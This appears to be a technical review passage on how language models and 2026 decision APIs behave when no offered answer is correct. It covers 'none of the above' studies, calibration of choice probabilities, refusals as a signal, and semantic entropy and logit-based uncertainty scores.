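DeepSeek-V3, the best model on the last version, scored 65.7%, compared with 90.8% on the original questions. Accuracy fell least in mathematics and most in subjects such as business ethics. The abstract gives drops of 14.6% for mathematical reasoning and 48.1% for business ethics, while the analysis by subject gives 18% for college mathematics and 66.3% for business ethics. Tam and colleagues suggest that a model can calculate the answer to a mathematics problem and then look for it on the list. A question about ethics often requires comparing the options, which works less well if the best one is missing.

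People find such questions harder too. Tam and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by DiBattista and colleagues in which students' average score fell by about a third, from 0.614 to 0.418, when "none of the above" was the right answer. The models' scores fell by just over half, although the tests were different.

Some of the models' errors could come from not knowing the right answer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, therefore used only questions that a model answered correctly whatever the order of the options. When "none of the above" replaced the right answer to these MMLU questions, Llama 3 70B chose it only 22.6% of the time and GPT-4o 60.3%.

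Wang and colleagues propose that models choose the least incorrect option without judging it to be the only correct one. When they asked about each option separately, Llama 3 70B accepted 97.2% of the right options but also 58.3% of the wrong ones. This result fits their hypothesis, but a general tendency to say "yes" could also explain it.

More recent models do better, at least in mathematics. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, deleted the right answers to ten-option mathematics questions and told models to abstain if no option was correct. They excluded 119 of 1,237 questions because the labelled answer was wrong or another option could also be right. For example, one question had the answer "1:04", the benchmark's way of writing 1:4, but also offered the equivalent ratio "15:60". On questions that each model had solved in all three attempts, Gemini 3.0 Flash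 still chose a wrong option 9.1% of the time, GPT-5 10.2% and Claude Sonnet 5 19.4%. The problem was worse outside mathematics. GPT-5 mini chose a wrong option for 12.8% of the mathematics questions and 42.2% of a smaller set from many subjects.

### Confidence after the answer is gone

*When No Answer Is Correct*, a June 2026 study of questions about videos, found that removing the correct option barely changed models' confidence. In six models, the distributions of confidence in the chosen option before and after the removal largely overlapped, so a confidence threshold would not reliably catch the errors. For two Gemma 3 models, most values were close to 1.0 both before and after. The probability of "none of the above" was usually close to 0.

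Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 68.9% of the original video questions correctly, but chose "none of the above" only 33.9% of the time when that was the correct answer. When it had neither that option nor any hint that the answer might be missing, it objected to the list in 2.4% of cases. Across nine models, the odds of choosing "none of the above" were 2.7 to 5.5 times higher for questions that the model had originally answered correctly. Most models still usually chose a wrong option for these questions.

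In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (August 2026) compared stated confidence with token-based confidence on 500 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. They replaced each right answer with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Stated confidence is the number a model writes when asked how sure it is. Token-based confidence is the softmax probability of the letter it chose, calculated over only the four option letters.

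| Model | Chose "insufficient information" | Stated confidence | Token-based confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 0.863 | 0.883 |
| GPT-4o mini | 36.8% | 0.871 | 0.913 |
| GPT-5 | 19.2% | 0.691 | not available |
| Llama 3 8B | 15.6% | 0.970 | 0.280 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.8% | 0.998 | 0.657 |

Llama 3's average stated confidence had been 0.908 on the original questions, so it rose when the correct option was removed. GPT-5's fell, as it should, from 0.809 to 0.691, but that was still far too high for a model that was right 19.2% of the time.

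Llama 3's token-based confidence of 0.280 shows that it was unsure which option was right, although its stated confidence did not reflect this. The minimum with four letters is 0.25, so the model had almost no preference among them. If it had been sure that all three medical answers were wrong, it would have given a high probability to the letter for "insufficient information".

The wording of that option also makes the results hard to interpret. Tahermazandarani and colleagues removed the answer from the list but left the facts in the question intact. A model that knows the answer could reasonably reject the option as false, because the question still contains enough information to determine the answer. This may be one reason GPT-5, the most accurate model on the original questions, chose the option only half as often as GPT-4o. The abstention rates therefore probably understate how often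 the models could tell that the correct answer was missing.

### The probability outside the list

A language model's softmax covers its whole vocabulary, usually tens of thousands of tokens or more, while an image classifier's covers only its classes. After the word "Answer:", the model can give probability to "A", to "None", or to the first word of "The designer is not listed". It can therefore express that no option fits, even if the list doesn't include "none of the above".

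Evaluators often discard this information. They keep only the probabilities of the option letters and divide each by their sum, which is called renormalizing. Suppose a model gives these probabilities for its next token after two questions about who designed a bridge:

| Next token | Designer is on the list | Designer is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.882 | 0.180 |
| B | 0.069 | 0.014 |
| C | 0.029 | 0.006 |
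| "None" | 0.005 | 0.550 |
| "The" | 0.010 | 0.200 |
| All other tokens | 0.005 | 0.050 |
| Sum for A, B and C | 0.980 | 0.200 |
| A after renormalizing | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The evaluator reports "A, 90%" for both questions. On the second, the model was more likely to begin its reply with "None" than with any of the letters, but the reported figure doesn't show this because of the division by 0.200.

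The summed probability of the letters is evidence of whether any option is right, but it is not the probability that one is. The token "The" could begin "The answer is A" as well as "The designer is not listed". If each continuation is equally likely, the model chooses an option with a probability of at least 0.30 and rejects the list with a probability of at least 0.65. To find out how likely each continuation is, an evaluator has to let the model finish its replies. An instruction to reply with a single letter also raises the sum, whether or not any option is right.

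When Wang and colleagues asked models whether individual options were correct, they measured the probabilities of "yes" and "no" over the whole vocabulary. For correct options that Llama 3 8B accepted on MMLU, the average probability of "yes" was only 16.4%. The probability of "no" was lower still, so more than two-thirds of the probability went to other tokens. Some of that probably reflects other ways of beginning the same answer rather than doubt.

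Renormalizing does less harm if the list includes a null option and the evaluator keeps its letter, as in the video and clinical studies. The null option then receives a share of the probability, but that share is informative only if the model has learned to use the option. Training that rarely rewards rejecting the list can make the share uninformative even when the evaluator keeps it.

Góral, Wiśnios and colleagues (2024), in *Wait, that's not an option*, compared models at different stages of training. They gave them simple addition problems with two wrong options and told them to respond only with A or B. A model passed if it objected or gave the right sum anyway. The base version of Qwen2-Math-7B, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, passed 99% of the time, while the version trained on human preferences passed 16% of the time. DeepSeekMath-7B's pass rate fell from 92%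 for the base version to 12% after instruction training, then rose to 100% after further training on preferences.

Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on questions in which "none of the above" was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Its accuracy rose from 28.5% to 57.7% when that option was right, but fell from 64.1% to 54.7% when it was wrong. Part of the improvement therefore came from the model choosing that option more often. The average of the two accuracies still rose by about 10 percentage points, so the model also became better at distinguishing when the option was right.

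### Detection or habit

A model may choose a wrong option even when it has the information to reject it. Góral and colleagues replaced the numerical options in addition questions with random nouns, such as "chair" and "apple", and GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku still chose one every time. Both models very likely had the information that a chair is not the sum of two numbers, so the instruction to pick a letter explains their choices better than a lack of information does. Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost never objected to wrong numerical answers by default, but did so 99% of the time when the prompt warned that the answer might be missing.

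The researchers also gave 50 people 27 ordinary questions and 3 with no correct option. Participants caught an average of 2.02 of the 3, and 14 people caught none. At least 29 must therefore have caught all three, so most participants noticed the missing answer either every time or never. They seem to have differed more in how they approached the test than in how much they knew.

Kim and Jung compared two instructions on questions that the models had reliably solved. When told to abstain if unsure, Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option 32.5% of the time. When told to abstain if none of the choices was correct, it chose a wrong option 9.1% of the time. All six models in the comparison did better with the second instruction. That instruction may help because it reveals that the answer could be missing, but it also sets a different condition for abstaining. A model can be sure of the answer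 and sure that it is not listed, in which case "unsure" describes it poorly.

The size of the penalty for a wrong answer made little difference. The scoring rule in the prompt gave 4 points for a right answer and 0 for abstaining. With a penalty of 0.5, a model should choose an option if its probability of being right is above 1/9. With a penalty of 2, the threshold is 1/3. GPT-5 mini chose a wrong option 13.1% of the time with the smaller penalty and 13.2% with the larger one. Either it usually gave those options a probability above 1/3, or it did not use the scoring rule to decide.

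Some failures depend on how the null option is worded and where it appears. When Tam and colleagues varied the wording, GPT-4o mini's accuracy ranged from 37.6% with "Answer not found" to 49.4% with a statement that none of the options was correct. For a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the range was 13.4% to 32.3%. In the video study, the rate at which Qwen3-VL-8B chose "none of the above" varied across the four positions, from 18.2% in first place to 29.6% in third. These effects are large enough to distort a comparison of two models, but no wording or position came close to eliminating the failures.

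The wrong options can matter even more. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, models chose "none of the above" for 93% to 100% of lists made of random wrong choices, but for 7% to 37% of cases from the European Court of Human Rights with their original wrong choices. Rejecting options unrelated to the question is easy, so it is little evidence of whether a model can reject a plausible wrong answer.

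Choosing "none of the above" does not prove that a model detected that the right answer was missing. *RealFin* (2026) replaced the right answers to finance questions with this option and checked whether the models' reasoning supported their choices. Eight models chose the option correctly much more often than they explained why no answer was justified. They may have used it as a fallback when they could not solve the problem.

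The best protection against such mistakes is to include questions that still list the right answer. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026), adding a null option to questions of this kind about birds lowered the accuracy of the image model InternVL2.5-8B from 61.4% to 55.7%. If the right answer had been removed from every question, the model's tendency to choose the null option would have counted as a success.

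*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error in several formats, using questions about long passages. In one format, each question had its own list of options, which included "none of these". In another, called pooling, the model matched five questions to a shared list of options from which the researchers had deleted two of the right answers. The instructions allowed the reply "none", but it was not on the list. The table shows how often three of the models rejected the options.

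| Model and format | Answer missing | Answer present |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, printed option | 89.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, pooled | 83.3% | 20.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, printed option | 44.7% | 8.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, pooled | 7.8% | 2.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, printed option | 54.3% | 18.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, pooled | 0.2% | 0.0% |

A model that rejected lists at random would have the same rate in both columns. With the printed option, Qwen3-8B rejected lists almost three times as often when the answer was missing, so it had some ability to detect missing answers. Pooling hid that ability almost completely. Matching five questions at once was probably not the main difficulty, because Qwen3-8B rejected only 2.5% of ordinary lists with missing answers when the instructions allowed "none" but the option was not printed. It failed mostly because it rarely gave a reply that was not in the list.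 Gemini 3.8 Flash depended much less on the format.

Reasoning about each option before answering also helps. In the video study, Qwen3-VL-8B chose "none of the above" 48.2% of the time when it did this, up from 17.4%. The average reply grew from about 8 tokens to 1,057, and accuracy on the original questions fell from 67.0% to 63.9%. The prompt told the model to check each option against the video, which would explain the improvement if models normally compare options with each other instead.

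### The null option as a confidence signal

A null option can be useful even if the model never chooses it. Kapikiran, Decker and Runkler (2026), in *Also Smaller Models Can Reasonably Self-Evaluate Their Confidence*, had models write four answers to a question and then choose the best from a list. In one version, the list also included "none of the above". The system still had to pick one of the four answers, but it used the probability of the null option as a measure of doubt:

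confidence = −p(none of the above)

The researchers calculated this probability over the letters of the four answers and the null option. They tested it with GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Ministral-3-3B on three question sets. They also compared it with the log-probability of the chosen letter. The table shows the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones.

| Model and questions | Chosen letter | Null option |
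|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, common misconceptions | 0.510 | 0.566 |
| GPT-4.1, MMLU | 0.516 | 0.583 |
| GPT-4.1, medicine | 0.554 | 0.616 |
| Ministral-3-3B, common misconceptions | 0.563 | 0.618 |
| Ministral-3-3B, MMLU | 0.545 | 0.676 |
| Ministral-3-3B, medicine | 0.549 | 0.678 |

The null option was better in all six cases. Kapikiran and colleagues also subtracted the null option's probability from a separate yes-or-no judgment of the chosen answer, which improved the AUROC in five of the six. Accuracy hardly changed, so the method helped identify which answers to trust.

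The score for the chosen letter was not renormalized, so a model could have lowered it by giving probability to unlisted tokens. Yet the score was little better than guessing. This suggests that keeping the whole vocabulary is not enough if the prompt strongly favors a letter. Adding a null option gives the model a letter for expressing doubt about all four answers.

The signal is still modest. On the questions about common misconceptions, asking GPT-4.1 whether a single answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.708, better than either score in the table. The AUROC also measures how well a score predicts whether the chosen answer was right, not whether any of the four was. If the model wrote one right answer but chose a wrong one, a low probability for "none of the above" would be correct, but it would count as misplaced confidence in this test.

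Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (*Second Guess*, May 2026) used the null option differently, with four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They asked each question twice, the second time with "I don't know" added at a random position. If the model's answer changed in any way, the system abstained. Averaged over four benchmarks, wrong answers fell from 40.3% of questions to 20.1%. The system also withheld right answers to 9.3% of questions, for a net improvement of 10.8 percentage points.

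The models rarely chose "I don't know". On one benchmark, Qwen3-4B changed only 2 of its wrong answers to that option and 21 to other options. The method therefore mostly measures how stable the choice among the original options is. Some of the instability may come from position effects, because inserting a new option changes the letters of the options after it.

When the right answer is among the options, stability is a reasonable sign of whether a model can identify it. Stability is less suitable when the right answer has been removed, because if one wrong option looks clearly better than the others, a model may choose it both times, and the system will treat the answer as reliable.

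## Decision models that return a probability for each choice

Several decision models introduced in 2026 choose among answers without writing any text. A developer sends the model some data, a question and a list of allowed choices, and it returns a probability for each choice. Examples include Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI and GPT-6 Luna Decisions from OpenAI.

Jev accepts three main types of question. A Choice offers up to 255 options, whose probabilities add up to 1. A Score rates the data on a scale with 2 to 10 described levels, and a Noul asks for the probability that a statement is true. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) describes nearly the same three types. The models are also cheap. Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, sent Jev 346,009 requests for less than $10. At that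 price, software can make thousands of decisions that nobody reads, so its developers need the probabilities to decide which ones a person should check.

The makers encourage this use. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) promises "calibrated probabilities and confidence scores" with every answer. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), TypeSafe aims for answers with a probability of 80% to be right about 80% of the time, and developers can test Jev on their own data to set thresholds for human review. Liquid AI also describes its probabilities as calibrated, and OpenAI recommends thresholds for routing, filtering and review.

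Almeida adds that Jev "can't" hallucinate. This is true in the sense that Jev can't return a choice that isn't on the list. But if the right answer isn't on the list, any choice it returns is wrong.

Jev's separate confidence score does not help with this. For K choices with a highest probability of p_max, Deußer and colleagues give the formula as

confidence = (K × p_max − 1) / (K − 1)

The result is 0 when all choices are equally probable and 1 when one choice has all the probability. For probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, it is (2.7 − 1) / 2 = 0.85, whether or not the list is likely to contain the right answer.

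### Calibration with and without a right choice

Jev's probabilities are fairly well calibrated on ordinary benchmarks. Deußer and colleagues pooled 279,925 of its Choice answers from 22 datasets and found a calibration error of 2.8 percentage points. The error was much larger on some datasets where Jev was often wrong, reaching 27.9 points for emotions in short texts. Confidence also helped identify which answers to trust. On messages from bank customers, accuracy rose from 79.7% to 96.3% when the researchers kept only the more confident half.

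Rushab Munot's *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (October 2026) also includes lists in which every choice is wrong. One of its datasets, ECtHR, gives the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights and asks which of ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the state violated. Of 1,000 cases, 655 have one violated article and 153 have none. Munot sent each of these cases with the articles in ten different orders.

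| Model | Calibration error, one violated article | Mean confidence, no violated article |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 3 points | 0.83 |
| Liquid d1 | 1 point | 0.87 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 1 point | 0.87 |

Confidence here means the highest probability on the list. If no article is right, every answer is wrong, so accuracy is 0 and the calibration error equals the mean confidence. For d1, the error rises from 1 point to 87. The model is well calibrated for the probability that an article is right, given that one of them is. Its score does not include the other factor in the product from the opening example, the probability that one of the articles is right.

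Suppose a developer runs d1 on all 808 of these cases, 81% of which have a right answer. If scores of 0.87 are equally common in cases with and without a right answer, answers with that score will be right about 0.81 × 0.87 = 70% of the time. Such scores may be somewhat less common when no article is right. Confidence would then give some information about whether an answer exists, but it still wouldn't be the probability that the answer is right.

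Molas (2026) argues more generally in *Jev can't be calibrated* that Jev gives two companies the same probability for the same message even if the rest of their mail differs, so it may be calibrated for only one of them. Molas recommends treating Jev's outputs as scores and recalibrating them on labeled examples from the company's own data. If those examples include cases with no right choice, recalibration could lower 0.87 to 0.70, but it would do so for every case with that score. This would correct the average without showing which cases have no right choice.

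### How a choice's share changes when others are removed

A second experiment shows how much a choice's probability depends on the other choices. In HotpotQA, each question comes with up to ten passages, two of which are needed to answer it. Munot removed the needed passage with the higher probability in one test and both needed passages in another.

| Model | Lower right passage, full list | Same passage, other right one removed | Top wrong passage, both right ones removed |
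|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.17 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Liquid d1 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.65 |

The question and the passage are the same in the first two columns of numbers, but the passage's average probability roughly quadruples from the first to the second. When no right passage remains, the top wrong passage gets about the same probability as the right one did in the second column. The last two columns are not exactly comparable, because one averages the probability of a particular passage and the other averages the highest probability on each list. Still, their values are close enough to show that a probability of 0.65 is poor evidence that a passage is useful.

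Shares can also differ for reasons unrelated to the content of the choices. Munot gave three models lists of five identical copies of one correct choice, each labeled with a random code. Each copy should have received 0.20. The average gap between the highest and lowest shares was 17 to 26 percentage points for Jev, depending on the dataset, and 37 to 79 points for the other two models, which usually favored the first copy.

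### Adding "none of the above"

A developer can let the models reject a list by adding "none of the above" as a choice. Munot did this with four kinds of list in which every other choice was wrong. Some contained random choices from elsewhere in the dataset, while others kept the question's original wrong choices. The table shows how often each model chose "none of the above".

| Wrong choices | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
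|---|---|---|---|
| Random tools (MetaTool) | 95% | 98% | 93% |
| Random passages (HotpotQA) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Original passages (HotpotQA) | 84% | 88% | 79% |
| Original articles (ECtHR) | 37% | 7% | 17% |

The models did worse as the wrong choices became more plausible. The original wrong passages are often related to the question, whereas random passages usually are not. For the question "who is older, Maria Sharapova or Chanda Rubin?", most of the original wrong passages describe tournaments in which Rubin played, but none gives a date of birth. In the legal cases, a person has complained to the court about a violation, so the facts usually relate to some article even if the court found that the state had complied with it. To choose "none of the above", a model has to judge that the relevant article was not violated, and noticing that a choice is off topic does not help.

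This suggests that the null option mostly reflects a poor match between the question and the choices. The evidence is not conclusive, because the datasets differ in other ways. Legal judgments are hard, and a model that always predicted a violation would be right about 85% of the time on the full set of 1,000 cases.

Deußer and colleagues tested how well Jev uses a null option, both when the list contains a right choice and when it doesn't. They added an explicit out-of-scope option to CLINC150, a set of user requests with 150 known intents. Jev correctly labeled 77.6% of the out-of-scope requests, and 94.1% of the requests it labeled out of scope really were. The test included 1,000 out-of-scope requests among 5,500, so Jev wrongly rejected about 49 of the other 4,500, or 1%. A null option can therefore work well when the choices are distinct and the developer has described what counts as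 out of scope.

Newer products include the option for some tasks. Liquid AI's *d1.2* (2026) describes a November successor to d1 that can read a value, such as the amount due, from an invoice and returns "not found" if the invoice does not show it. TrustList's directory entry, *d1.2*, notes that the company claims a calibration error of 1.2 points on 13 benchmarks and that nobody has published an independent test. Even if the figure is right, it would not show how often "not found" is correct unless the benchmarks include missing values.

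### Refusals as a second signal

GPT-6 Luna Decisions sometimes returns a refusal instead of probabilities. In Munot's tests, it did so for 46% of the lists of random choices (14,420 of 31,435), but for only 4.4% of the lists that were neither random nor made of identical copies. Jev and d1 never returned a refusal.

To find out what triggers a refusal, Munot resent one refused request with various changes. The model answered when Munot changed the question to one that a listed passage fitted, added a fitting passage to the list, or added "none of the above". The model seems to refuse when it detects that nothing on the list fits and has no other way to indicate this. One request is weak evidence, but the large difference in refusal rates supports the same conclusion.

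The 46% probably understates the effect. About a third of the random lists (9,975) already included "none of the above". If the model answered all of those, as it did in the repeated request, it refused 14,420 of the remaining 21,460, or 67%.

These refusals contain information that the probabilities lack. When the model did answer a random list without a null option, its mean confidence was 0.79 for tools and 0.71 for passages. A program that treats a refusal as a technical fault, and retries or falls back on a default choice, loses the information in the refusal. But a refusal comes with no reason or score, so a developer cannot set a threshold for it or tell whether it was caused by a missing answer or something else.

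### A yes-or-no question for each choice

Another approach is to ask about each choice separately. The resulting probabilities can all be low, as with the one-versus-rest outputs of an image classifier. In Munot's tests, the calibration error was 3 to 9 percentage points across all answers, but 8 to 18 points when answers with a probability of "yes" below 0.1 were excluded. Those low-probability answers made up between 46% and 78% of the total, and nearly all of them concerned choices that were clearly wrong. Including such easy cases lowers the average error. For example, if 70% of answers are off by 1 point and 30% are off by 12, the overall error is only 4.3 points.

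The low probabilities matter too when the aim is to find out whether any choice is right. If at most one of ten choices can be right, the probability that one of them is right is the sum of their probabilities. Ten probabilities of 0.05 add up to 0.50, while ten of 0.01 add up to 0.10. The difference of 4 percentage points per choice barely affects the calibration error, but it changes the probability that any choice is right by 40 points.

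The wording of the question can matter more than either problem. For the question about Rubin and Sharapova, Munot asked about each passage in three ways. The table shows the probability of "yes" for Rubin's passage, for Sharapova's, and for the highest-scoring of the other eight passages.

| Question about the passage | Jev | Liquid d1 | GPT-6 Luna Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it support the answer? | 0.31, 0.14, 0.05 | 0.16, 0.07, 0.05 | 0.47, 0.00, 0.01 |
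| Is it needed to answer? | 0.61, 0.40, 0.05 | 0.53, 0.41, 0.03 | 1.00, 0.87, 0.80 |
| Does it answer part of the question? | 0.63, 0.52, 0.10 | 0.81, 0.52, 0.08 | 1.00, 0.96, 0.50 |

With the first wording and a threshold of 0.5, all three models would reject every passage, and a developer would wrongly conclude that the answer was missing. The low probabilities are defensible because neither date of birth answers the question on its own. With the second wording, GPT-6 Luna Decisions would accept at least one useless passage.

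Larger tests of Jev by Deußer and colleagues found that its probabilities were too low on some tasks and too high on others. On eight datasets with a single yes-or-no question, the probability of "yes" averaged 46.5%, while the true rate was 51.8%. When they asked about many labels at once, most of them rare, the average was 20.9% and the true rate was 4.1%. Jev answers each question in isolation, so it cannot take into account, for example, that only one or two of 28 emotions usually apply to a text. It still ranked the answers well. On a dataset of unfair contract terms, using 1,000 labeled examples to choose a threshold for each label raised the F1 score from 0.50 to 0.75.

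When several choices are right, separate questions are not clearly better than shares at finding them. Munot looked for the threshold that most often selected every right choice and no wrong one. On the original lists, the best thresholds for shares were between 0.02 and 0.08, far below the 0.25 that TypeSafe uses in an example, and they selected exactly the right choices for 34% to 64% of lists. Separate questions did worse than shares in eight of nine comparisons. However, they make it possible to reject the whole list, which shares allow only with a null option.

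### A suppressed third value

In *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, Porcedda (2026) argues that Jev already has a measure of unresolved doubt, but that Choice answers leave it out. The evidence comes from 365 questions about chance events whose exact probability is known. In one question, there are 800 objects called zors and 200 called nifs, and the statement to judge is that a randomly drawn object is a zor, which has a probability of 0.8. Porcedda posed each question as a Noul, as a Choice between "True" and "False", and as a Score with ten levels from "Completely false" to "Completely true".

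Each answer's accuracy is 1 minus the distance between Jev's probability and the correct one. The average was 0.918 for Noul, 0.886 for the average level of the Score, and only 0.764 for Choice, which tended to give "True" too much probability. Porcedda explains the difference by supposing that Jev divides its probability among three values, true (T), uncertain (U) and false (F), and that Choice drops the second:

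P(True in a Choice) = T / (T + F) = T / (1 − U)

This has the same form as a softmax that omits the possibility of no right answer. Porcedda takes T from the Score answer, s, and models U as a curve:

U = s^0.53 × (1 − s)^1.01

The two exponents are the values that best reproduce Jev's Choice answers. If s is 0.40, U is 0.367 and F is the remaining 0.233, so a Choice would report 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.233) = 0.632. Reversing the calculation converts a reported 0.632 back to 0.40.

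The correction can change a decision. Suppose a program must approve a transaction, reject it or defer to a person. A wrong decision costs 100, deferring costs 45 and a right decision costs nothing. If Jev gives a probability of 0.632 that approval is right, there are three ways to use the number:

| Probability that approval is right | Loss from approving | Loss from rejecting | Loss from deferring | Decision |
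|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported: 0.632 | 36.8 | 63.2 | 45 | Approve |
| Corrected: 0.400 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 45 | Reject |
| Interval: 0.400 to 0.767 | 60.0 at worst | 76.7 at worst | 45 | Defer |

The interval runs from T to T + U because the uncertain part could turn out to be true or false. The last row uses the worst case for each action. This rule is more cautious than minimizing the expected loss, so the decision to defer depends on both the rule and the third value.

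Porcedda reports in the abstract that recovering the third value raises the median accuracy of Choice answers from 0.771 to 0.978. The 0.978 is for an interval, which counts as fully accurate whenever it contains the correct probability. The intervals are 0.292 wide on average, and an interval from 0 to 1 would always score 1. The comparable figure for a single corrected probability is 0.903. That is still a large improvement, and an impressive one because Porcedda fitted the curve to Jev's own Score and Choice answers, not to the correct probabilities. But a developer could do better by asking a Noul question instead, since uncorrected Noul answers had a mean accuracy of 0.918, compared with 0.880 for corrected Choice answers.

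The results are consistent with a third value but don't rule out other explanations. They show that Choice answers are distorted in a regular way, but a curve with two adjustable exponents could describe many regular distortions. A simple preference for "True", combined with overconfidence, might produce a similar one. Porcedda acknowledges that the results "indicate, but they don't prove" that Jev represents a third value internally.

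The questions also have definite answers. A person who knows that 400 of 1,000 objects are zors has no reason to say "I don't know" when asked for the probability of drawing one. The outcome of the draw is uncertain, but the list of choices is complete because either "True" or "False" will be right.

Finally, U depends only on s. It peaks at about 0.37 when s is about 0.34, and falls to 0 when s is 0 or 1. Suppose Jev gives a Score of 0.40 both for a bag with exactly 400 zors in 1,000 and for a bag whose contents nobody has described. U is 0.367 for both, although only the second lacks the information needed to give a probability. To tell the two apart, a developer would need a signal that can differ between questions with the same Score, such as the probability of an explicit "cannot be determined" option.

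## Questions answered from memory

A decision model receives a list of choices, but a language model asked who designed a town's bridge, without options or a passage, has to produce its own candidates from what it learned in training. A developer can collect more candidates by repeating the question. The answers show how the model divides its probability among the candidates, but they do not directly show whether any candidate is right.

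### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced it in 2023, and Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, set out the procedure. The developer samples several answers and groups those that mean the same thing, so "Anna Berg" and "It was Anna Berg" count as one. Each group's share p_k is the total probability of its answers divided by the total for all the sampled answers. Then:

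semantic entropy = −(the sum over groups of p_k × log p_k)

If all the sampled answers are equally probable, five samples can give results like these:

| Sampled answers | Shares | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Five different engineers | 0.2 each | 1.61 |
| One engineer four times, another once | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.50 |
| The same engineer five times | 1 | 0 |

Without the grouping, five wordings of one answer would look like complete disagreement.

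The entropy in the last row is 0 whether or not the model has named the right engineer. Dividing by the total for the sampled answers has the same effect as softmax, because the shares add up to 1 even if every answer is wrong. The first row is also ambiguous, because one of the five engineers may be the right one, or none may be. If the question had been "Name someone who designed a bridge", all five could be right.

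Models often repeat the same wrong answer. Ma, Pan and colleagues tested two models on TriviaQA and on a set of short factual questions in Chinese. When all of a model's sampled answers to a question agreed, the shared answer was wrong 14% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and the question set.

Popular misconceptions are a likely source of such errors, since a model that has learned one may repeat it every time. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones. Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite misconceptions, the probes had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models and did far better than semantic entropy. On ordinary factual questions, the two methods did about equally well.

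Probes trained on one dataset transferred poorly to others, with AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.66. Training on several datasets together raised the range to between 0.73 and 0.91 for instruction-tuned models with at least a billion parameters. The probes also scored answers that the researchers supplied, so a developer who wanted to know whether any answer was right would first need a list of candidates that included the right one.

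### Returning to the logits

Ma, Pan and colleagues try to separate reliable agreement from unreliable agreement by going back to the logits. Their score, Semantic Energy, applies to the group that contains the answer under consideration. If n is the number of samples, then:

Semantic Energy = −(1/n) × (the sum, over answers in the group, of the average logit of their tokens)

As with the energy score for images, lower values mean more confidence, but this score uses only the logits of the tokens the model wrote. Suppose a model gives five matching answers to each of two questions, with average logits of 20 for the first and 12 for the second. Semantic entropy is 0 for both, while the energies are −20 and −12. If only three of five answers matched, with an average logit of 20, the energy would also be −12. The score therefore mixes agreement between answers with the size of the logits.

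The table shows how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones. On questions where all samples agreed, semantic entropy had an AUROC of exactly 50%, because it gave each of those questions the same score.

| Model and questions | Wrong when all samples agreed | Energy AUROC when all agreed | Entropy AUROC, all questions | Energy AUROC, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 44% | 66.7% | 71.6% | 76.1% |
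| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 25% | 62.1% | 69.6% | 74.8% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese | 23% | 58.9% | 77.4% | 80.2% |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 14% | 65.8% | 75.1% | 81.0% |

The improvement is modest. When all samples agreed and the threshold let 95% of right answers pass, 80% to 88% of wrong answers passed too. Semantic entropy, the only probability-based baseline, is constant when all samples agree, so any score with some relation to correctness will beat it. The average probability of the written tokens might have done so too. The experiment therefore shows that the logits contain some useful information, but not that the probabilities lack it. Every question had an answer, so the AUROC measures how well energy predicts whether the model was right, not how well it detects that no answer exists.

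Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, start from the opposite failure, in which low probability does not mean ignorance. When they asked LLaMA-2 to name a president, it gave "Barack" a probability of only 0.377, because it knew many suitable names. For a question about the future of the universe, its top probability was much higher, because it knew only one hypothesis. Their method, LogTokU, treats the K largest logits for the next token as amounts of evidence:

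epistemic uncertainty = K / (the sum of logit + 1 over the K tokens)

This is the formula for vacuity in evidential image classifiers, with logits in place of learned evidence. A second number measures how evenly the evidence is divided. Together they give four cases:

| | Evidence spread over several tokens | Evidence mostly for one token |
|---|---|---|
| Much evidence | The model knows several suitable tokens | The model is sure |
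| Little evidence | The model does not know | The model is guessing, but has a favorite |

Softmax turns logits of 20 and 18 into probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and gives the same probabilities for 30 and 28. LogTokU gives the first pair an epistemic uncertainty of 2/40 = 0.05 and the second 2/60 = 0.033. Distinguishing the pairs is an improvement only if the extra 10 in each logit reflects more evidence.

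Ma, Chen and colleagues argue that training penalizes a change in the overall level of the logits. They base this on rewriting the cross-entropy loss as the loss of an evidential network plus terms that restrain the logits. But these parts add up to the cross-entropy loss, which does not depend on the overall level, so when the level changes, a rise in one part must be offset by an equal fall in the others. *Semantic Energy*, a later paper with the same lead author, is more cautious and acknowledges that logits resemble energies only because of how a network's weights start out and how training regularizes them.

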